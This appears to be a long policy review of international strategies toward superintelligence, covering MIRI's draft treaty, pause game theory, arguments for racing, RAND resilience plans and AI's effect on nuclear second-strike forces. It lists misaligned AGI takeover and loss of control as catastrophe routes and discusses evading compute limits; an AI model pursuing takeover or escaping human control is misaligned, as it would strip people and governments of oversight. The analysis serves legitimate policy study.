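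Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, makes this argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he thinks a rival's superintelligence would be a threat whether or not the rival could control it. He thinks loss of control is much more likely, and stresses that if the United States won the race and its system escaped control, the US government would lose power as surely as China's would.

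Aguirre sees only four ways for the race to end. One side could win, but it would then have to stop nuclear-armed rivals who had seen it coming. The racers could wreck each other's ability to continue, probably through a catastrophic war. Several could reach superintelligence, leaving the world with uncontrolled systems or hostile governments that each command a superintelligence. Or they could stop, by agreement or under outside pressure.

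Aguirre compares this to the late Cold War, when research on nuclear winter suggested that even an unanswered attack would ruin the attacker, and the superpowers then cut their arsenals. They had already limited missile defences in 1972, about a decade before the research appeared, so it can't explain all their restraint. But Aguirre's point about incentives is sound, because a leader who thinks that winning is suicidal has a reason to stop even if no rival threatens them.

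Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is more than enough to justify such an agreement. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a stricter standard, set by the physicist Arthur Compton before the first atomic test. He would accept a risk of no more than three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and 10 per cent is over 30,000 times that limit.

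Nobody can yet calculate this risk, though, the way Compton's colleagues could calculate theirs. The survey records opinions about machines that do not exist. A ban can be justified without a precise figure, but only if the risk is well above negligible. Anyone who thinks the risk is tiny will care more about the medicines and wealth that a ban would delay.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

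Critics of a moratorium often say that each country would do better by cheating, even if all of them would be better off with a ban. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, test this claim with a game-theoretic model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026). Two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Whether a state does better by racing depends mainly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely.

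Suppose a state is certain to win if it races while its rival pauses, but racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Let a safe win be worth 1, a mutual pause 0 and a catastrophe −C. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7. If the state thinks a catastrophe would be six times as bad as a safe win would be good, it should prefer a mutual pause to a race it is sure to win. If the risk is only 5 per cent, the catastrophe would have to be more than 19 times as bad.

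If a rival is already racing to build superintelligence, a state that pauses alone still bears the risk from the rival's project and gives up its own chance of winning. It may therefore want a mutual pause but refuse to go first.

The full model produces four kinds of outcome. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, both may prefer a mutual pause but worry that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. Pausing becomes easier to justify if winning brings a smaller advantage.

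Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but argue that it is growing as fear of uncontrolled AI spreads. However, the open letters and polls they cite mostly reflect the views of researchers and the American public, while the model depends on what a handful of leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. A treaty would help most when both governments already want to pause and only distrust stops them.

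### What the MIRI agreement would halt

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI have drafted such a treaty. The full version (2025) has fifteen articles, most with notes on their reasoning and precedents. Article I forbids members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction develop it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

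Nobody can test for that safely, so Article IV limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must report it in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use only approved techniques |
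| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of post-training (further training of an existing model) | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. The treaty's technical staff could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

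Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden cluster would be of little use for banned training. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would check what the chips were being used for, and owners would have to switch off any that inspectors could not check. Members would also monitor chip factories and could agree to cap production.

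Article VIII restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". It covers four kinds of work:

1. Methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
2. Ways of spreading training over unmonitored sites or evading the limits on computation.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical staff would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal.

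The agreement would go this far because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of seven.

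The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to speed up AI research much. This reasoning is now outdated, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading companies. A treaty signed today would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that monitoring could become much harder, or even impossible, if governments waited.

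### Who would join, and how members would answer violations

The United States and China would join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years unless they enforced it on everyone else. Under Article III, the two governments would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus and oversees the technical staff. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members.

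Article XV requires a state to give a year's notice before leaving. During that year, it must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

Under Article XI, a member accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the member surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII defines these to include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence may take them, even against a state that never signed. Except in an emergency, the member taking action should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the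 threat has gone. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

As the Council's founding members, Washington and Beijing would each have a veto, so the Council could not find either in violation, or send it a surprise inspection, without that government's consent. If one suspected the other, it might have to rely on its own evidence and decide alone whether to use force. Both would have promised in advance not to treat a proportionate strike on their data centres as aggression, but it is hard to imagine either keeping that promise.

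The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology, end the United States' lead and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They respond to the concern about abuse by arguing that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

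Supporters of a ban also accept that governments are not ready to sign one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes starting with a joint American and Chinese pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Advance notice of large training runs would come next, and binding limits later. A near miss or a surge of public pressure might speed up this process.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and Aguirre's plan

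The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, is much shorter and has attracted far more support, with more than 71,000 signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work "safely and controllably".

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, among the signatories. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released at the same time, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported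 the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95 per cent do not want a race. That overstates the result, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to win.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, says it is a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". The text doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a scientific consensus, which countries' publics would have to agree, or what to do about a government that went ahead anyway. These omissions probably helped persuade both Bannon and Rice to sign.

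Aguirre wants to keep AI as a tool while ruling out systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable, and a highly intelligent general system may act only on request. Aguirre would let companies build all of these under lighter rules.

His plan relies mainly on computation caps and legal liability. To block superintelligence, the United States, China and others would agree on hard caps, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP for the total computation behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the speed at which a system runs. The first cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit, and the second is roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. To discourage systems that fall short of superintelligence but still combine all three properties, he would hold everyone responsible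 for such a system liable for the harm it does, even without proof of negligence. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. Companies could escape the strictest liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or safe.

Liability is quicker to introduce than a full regulatory regime, and it gives companies a reason to choose safer designs. But it does little to prevent the worst case, because nobody could sue if a catastrophe destroyed the courts. Aguirre would therefore also let judges halt dangerous projects in advance, and would add binding safety standards later. He concedes that better algorithms could make his caps obsolete, and it is disputed whether computation or generality is the better basis for a limit.

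### Does a ban need the threat of force?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would halt development either immediately or when a model showed hazardous abilities such as hacking. They object that armed forces want those abilities. They also argue that, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on too, making the treaty "toothless". They expect states to break their promises unless they are threatened with force.

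This is a fair criticism of the Statement taken alone, since it proposes no means of enforcement. It applies much less to the MIRI draft, which came out eight months after *Superintelligence Strategy* and includes inspections and a clause on military action. Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties often leave the threat of force implicit, but they make it explicit because they regard deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written in TIME in 2023 that the signatories of a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

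A ban with enforcement looks much like MAIM. Under both, a state that tries to build superintelligence should expect others to disable the project, trying milder measures before missiles. Supporters of both also want inspections and would eventually allow superintelligence under joint supervision. A treaty adds things a threat alone does not provide, such as agreed limits, a procedure for complaints and access to chips for states that comply. But if Washington and Beijing fell out over a suspected violation, they would go back to threatening each other.

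Hendrycks and colleagues and MIRI still disagree about what should trigger force. Hendrycks and colleagues would wait until a rival began an intelligence recursion. MIRI considers that far too late, because the breakout time, the time between crossing the line and obtaining superintelligence, might be too short for others to notice and respond. MIRI would rather draw the line at the concentration of computing power or at the factories that make advanced chips. Under its draft treaty, a training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence unless the technical staff have authorised it.

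An early trigger gives everyone more time but makes the threat of attack harder to believe. If a Chinese company repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3, it would exceed MIRI's limit threefold while producing a model that the world has had since 2024. An American president might well hesitate to bomb a data centre over that. A fully automated research programme would be a far more convincing reason to attack, but by then it might be too late.

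Scher and colleagues face the same trade-off over chips. If governments destroyed the existing stock and closed the factories, anyone who cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips under inspection instead, accepting a shorter breakout time so that people could go on using today's AI.

### What governments and companies had adopted by December 2026

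On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments have yet to negotiate the framework.

Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries that MIRI's plan needs first, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

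Six American companies have also promised their own government that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These promises come under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

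In Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting AI capabilities. It would let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if it passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it would not bind China.

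One company, Anthropic, has slowed down by choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), and its median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. This supports the view of Scher and colleagues that a halt has to cover everyone.

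None of these steps forbids superintelligence, and as of early December 2026 no treaty or other binding rule does. The European Union's AI Act is the strongest existing law. Since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. But Aguirre points out that the Act does not class superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it governs the use of AI within the EU without preventing its development. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not restrict what they build.

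Public Citizen and other nonprofits have gone to court instead. On 12 November, they sued five leading companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Because no law forbids superintelligence, they are relying on California's rules on unfair business practices.

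## The case against both: getting there first, or building resilience

MAIM and a ban would both require the leading country to give up its chance of building superintelligence before anyone else. Many American officials and AI executives reject that because they think the first country to succeed could dominate the others, so a democracy should build it first. Several strategists at RAND also reject both proposals, but they doubt that being first would matter so much, and they fear that governments which believe it does will fight over it.

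People in this debate often write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of superintelligence. They expect AGI either to be powerful enough on its own or to lead to superintelligence soon after.

### The case for a democratic lead

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The program would work mainly through private companies, unlike the original Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran in secret. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre firms multi-year contracts and top priority for their supplies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

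Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument before attacking it. Supporters of a race, they write, make four assumptions:

1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing, or is likely to.

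If all four are true, a country that holds back gives the advantage to someone else. Hendrycks and colleagues accept something close to the first three, so those who favour racing disagree with them mostly about whether a threat of sabotage could stop the rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the second assumption in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that "a billion superintelligent scientists" would leave all other militaries and their nuclear deterrents hopelessly outclassed within years.

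Dario Amodei's version doesn't need the technological lead to last. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the Anthropic chief executive proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead by securing the chip supply chain, delaying rivals' access to it and building AI quickly. The coalition would then become too strong for autocracies to challenge, and share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated and have more to gain from reaching an agreement. Rivals might eventually copy the coalition's models, but by then it would also lead in wealth and allies, which are much harder to copy.

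Amodei calls this coalition an "entente". Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects that it would strengthen an American military whose commander-in-chief had himself just invaded another country. Amodei shares part of this worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and he wants courts and legislatures to oversee such weapons. Without such safeguards, a democracy that held the lead might not stay democratic for long.

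People who favour racing have other reasons for speed. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so each year of delay could leave people ill or poor for longer. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Safety researchers may also need powerful models, both to study and to help with the research, in which case slowing AI development would slow their work too. A lead also leaves time for caution, since a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still be in front.

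*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the riskiest time is the period before AGI arrives, when no government can be sure what its rivals have or intend. She argues that a faster race would shorten that period and, if it were also more transparent, give governments a better shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, but a government that expects the winner to take everything has a strong reason to keep its progress secret.

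CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, is more hedged but still competitive. It recommends denying China American technology while opening diplomatic channels about AGI. It also wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. This last suggestion is prudent, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a decisive lead, because if the United States could catch up by stealing China's AGI, China could presumably catch up by stealing America's.

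### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Amodei changed his advice about speed in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI has been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that developers must slow its improvement so that safety work can keep up. Amodei still thinks that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf, a media scholar, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the slowdown.

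Those who still want to go as fast as possible were dismayed. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had posted all week about the importance of winning.

Amodei's two aims are compatible as long as the lead is long enough to allow a delay for safety work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States has a six-month lead, so four months of safety work would leave only two. A country whose rival is close behind cannot slow down much unless the rival does too. Racing therefore offers the most safety to a country that is far ahead, but a large lead is also what is most likely to frighten other countries.

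Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. A slightly better model would not obviously produce military domination, because factories, energy, minerals and allies matter too. If AI became so powerful that none of these mattered, it is unclear why the United States should expect to keep control of it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks it would not keep control. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the strategy of getting there first against American security interests, whatever one's ethics, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

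### The reply in *Against racing to AGI*

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting all four of the racers' assumptions. They argue that a race would still be a bad bet, even for the likely winner.

They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to seize power.
- A rival starts a preventive war.
- A succession of smaller disruptions leads to a general collapse.
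- People gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lose control of their societies.

Better alignment techniques directly address only the first. A company could build a perfectly obedient AGI and still provoke a war or put a tyrant in power. Preventing those outcomes takes laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which are slow to make however good the models are. A race leaves less time for them and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

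A race would also weaken the safety research that racers rely on. Much of this research is testing models for dangerous abilities, and a test is of little use to a developer who won't stop when a model fails it, for fear of falling behind. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Safety research does need powerful models, but that is a poor argument for racing, because researchers also need time to study them.

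Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the second assumption. The leader's advantage may depend on the size of the gap, so that a state at capability level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Racers tend to picture a threshold instead, beyond which the leader can overpower anyone on the level below. Large gaps are hard to open because followers can train on the leader's outputs or steal its models. The leading AI companies were at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out a well-resourced state. A recursion might open a large gap anyway, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage.

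Four sets of payoffs summarise the argument. Each row shows what a state gets from each outcome, with higher numbers better.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

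In the first two rows, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing no longer dominates in the third row, but it still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Only the last row gives a state a reason to hold back, and only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. Taken literally, the payoffs mean that chance must be more than one in three, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs, not their size.

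The argument therefore depends heavily on the rise from 3 to 5. That rise reflects the safety gains from slowing down and from cooperation, such as joint safety research and agreements with inspections and penalties. Two governments that separately decided not to race would not get all of these gains. The paper makes a good case that a working agreement is better than a race, but a weaker case that a government should hold back without one.

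Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that races may convince its rival to do the same. In 2025 they saw little sign of a race between governments. States were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They also cite a study that found no good evidence of a Chinese bid for AGI. They may be right about governments, but Karpf describes AI companies as in an outright race for market share and investment. Officials in Beijing could find American progress just as alarming if its motive were commercial.

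They are more ambivalent about MAIM. They think deterrence might allow time for cooperation, but doubt that it could halt progress permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving.

### Mazarr's alternative: restraint and resilience

Michael Mazarr begins with the weakest part of the case for racing, the assumption that there will be a single winner. If superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects, no country will suddenly have an overwhelming advantage. Fields such as biology are too complex for intelligence alone to produce quick results, and even good discoveries take years to test and manufacture. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) likewise expect AI to reshape the balance of power, but perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim.

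If so, the main danger on the way to superintelligence is a growing number of separate incidents. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, criminals might use it to attack a power grid, or a model might cause harm that nobody intended. Such problems may appear quickly, judging by Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Amodei says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Bombing a Chinese data centre would not prevent most of these incidents.

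Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists making biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.
2. **Intelligence.** Each government would watch the other's progress closely, and learn to detect misuse and loss of control. Mazarr thinks this will become more important than tracking rival armies.
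3. **Keeping up.** The United States would go on investing in AI and putting it to use, so that it never fell far enough behind to panic.
4. **Resilience.** It would disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through cyberattacks and other disruptions.

Resilience matters most to Mazarr because he thinks guaranteed retaliation, not the threat of a first strike, kept the nuclear peace. A country that could absorb an AI-enabled attack and still hit back would have less reason to fear a rival's progress or to attack first.

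Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because Washington and Beijing trust each other too little. His advice to keep up is more awkward, because American leaders want to stay ahead, and Chinese leaders may see an effort to avoid falling behind as an effort to win. Each side could follow his advice and still end up in the race he wants to prevent. Mazarr answers that neither government yet behaves as if defeat were near. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a long competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

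### The AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and then retaliate, as Wohlstetter wanted American bombers to be able to do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to be able to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever builds it first and however fast it comes.

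The strategy would protect the American AI ecosystem, so that a rival could not expect to stop its progress with sabotage or missiles. It would also protect the country's ability to defend itself as AI gives its rivals new weapons, by developing countermeasures quickly. An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes some of the means, which are hardened and dispersed infrastructure, spare capacity and protection for key staff. It also describes plans for a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses.

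In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller had already set out three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: denial, punishment, and offering the rival a better alternative, such as shared technology. Punishment is difficult when the victim cannot prove who was behind a covert attack, whereas defences work against any attacker. Mueller also stressed that a rival may attack because of what it believes AGI could do, even if that belief is wrong. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise, players' views of the first-mover advantage likewise shaped how seriously they considered destabilising options.

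Frelinger and Mueller want to preserve American technological progress, which they think attacks and crises threaten, so Rideout does not slow AI. It does not aim to win the race to AGI either. According to the anonymous review, they argue that a sprint for AGI is sensible only if five things are all true: the United States gets there first, the advantages come quickly, rivals do not attack beforehand, the lead lasts, and society copes with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but if each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five would be only about a third. Resilience would be worth having whether or not all five held. Another RAND paper goes further, suggesting that skill at managing AI risks could itself give a country an advantage.

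This is nearly the opposite of the advice from Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI projects to stay exposed so that rivals need not fear being locked out. The anonymous reviewer similarly argues that Beijing might see hardened data centres as preparation for a breakout. Frelinger and Mueller could answer that exposed projects tempt attackers, as exposed bombers did. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on whether a rival fears an American project it cannot stop more than it fears the consequences of trying to stop one.

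The Cold War comparison is also limited because an AI industry that survives sabotage but falls far behind may be of little use for defence, whereas a missile that survives an attack can still destroy a city ten years later, even if the enemy has built better missiles. The reviewer suggests that in a recursion, riding out the transition might only postpone "strategic irrelevance". There is also some tension between expecting an intelligence agency to spot new AI weapons early and doubting that anyone could spot AGI itself. The two tasks differ because a weapon has to be built and tested, but much of the work behind it could be done on ordinary commercial computers.

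### How long would a lead have to last?

The racers and the RAND strategists disagree most about whether a country could turn better AI into usable power before its rivals caught up. Suppose the United States builds superintelligence six months before China, and China neither steals it nor attacks. If decisive weapons then take two years to design, build and deploy, China will have had its own superintelligence for 18 months by the time the weapons are ready. If they take three months, the United States will have them three months before China has superintelligence.

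Aschenbrenner's strategy requires something like the second case, or a lead of several years. Amodei's coalition could work with a smaller advantage, but it would need time to recruit allies before the lead disappeared. Both strategies would look weaker if followers kept catching up within months, if the leader lost control of its own systems, or if a rival successfully attacked the leading project.

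Mazarr's argument depends on the first case being typical. Frelinger and Mueller's argument allows for faster change because it doesn't assume a particular course for AI, but their countermeasures still have to arrive in time, which may be easier in some fields than in others. A country can use a new cyberweapon as soon as its software works, and defenders can also release a patch quickly, but submarines take decades to replace. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The newest American submarines would then face sensors that their designers never expected. A few advances like that, all held by one country, would seriously undermine the resilience strategy.

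Resilience also offers less protection against an AI system that nobody controls. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, and well-defended networks would help against a system of limited ability. But if Aguirre and MIRI are right about superintelligence, a country could survive every foreign attack on its data centres and still lose control of its own AI.

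## Could AI defeat a nuclear second strike?

A lead in AI does not give a state a decisive strategic advantage while its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage on issues that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) similarly argues that a United States that had lost the AI race would do badly in proxy wars and could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea, but could still protect its own territory.

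Pimpale thinks AI could take away this protection by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to stop the victim from launching on warning (firing before the incoming warheads land). It would also have to destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has kept these tasks out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with most of the tasks, but doubt that any state could do all of them at once against a rival taking countermeasures.

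### Submarines

An attacker has to detect each submarine, distinguish it from everything else in the sea and follow it until a weapon arrives. AI could help by combining weak signals from many sources. Winter-Levy's examples are sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for faint wakes on the surface. Pimpale also suggests laser-scanning satellites, which in clear weather might find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Satellites would get only occasional glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. Today's drones have little endurance and cannot operate well on their own, though Pimpale expects AI to improve them.

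In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that better software can't fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose a navy searches 30 million square kilometres of ocean, one square kilometre at a time, and its detector mistakenly reports a submarine in one empty square in a million. Each sweep produces 30 false contacts. If ten submarines are at sea and the detector finds them all, three-quarters of its contacts are still false.

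Better AI might cut the false contacts from 30 to three, and an attacker with enough weapons could then fire at every remaining contact. But the defender can cheaply create more false contacts, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and can also jam the sensors.

Geography helps the defender too. Sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home than across an ocean, so Stefanick expects new undersea technology to protect submarines sooner than it threatens them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", areas near their coasts that aircraft, ships and attack submarines can guard, while American submarines rely on the size of the ocean. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt missile submarines, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

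The Cold War shows that a submarine force can be much more exposed than its owner thinks. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the Navy could follow almost all of them in the 1980s. Winter-Levy says it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike. Either way, the Soviet Union took years to adapt.

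Stefanick's forecast extrapolates from known techniques, so it doesn't cover a sensor that some future AI might invent. Winter-Levy concedes that nobody can rule out such a sensor.

### Mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks than submarines. The United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a detector.

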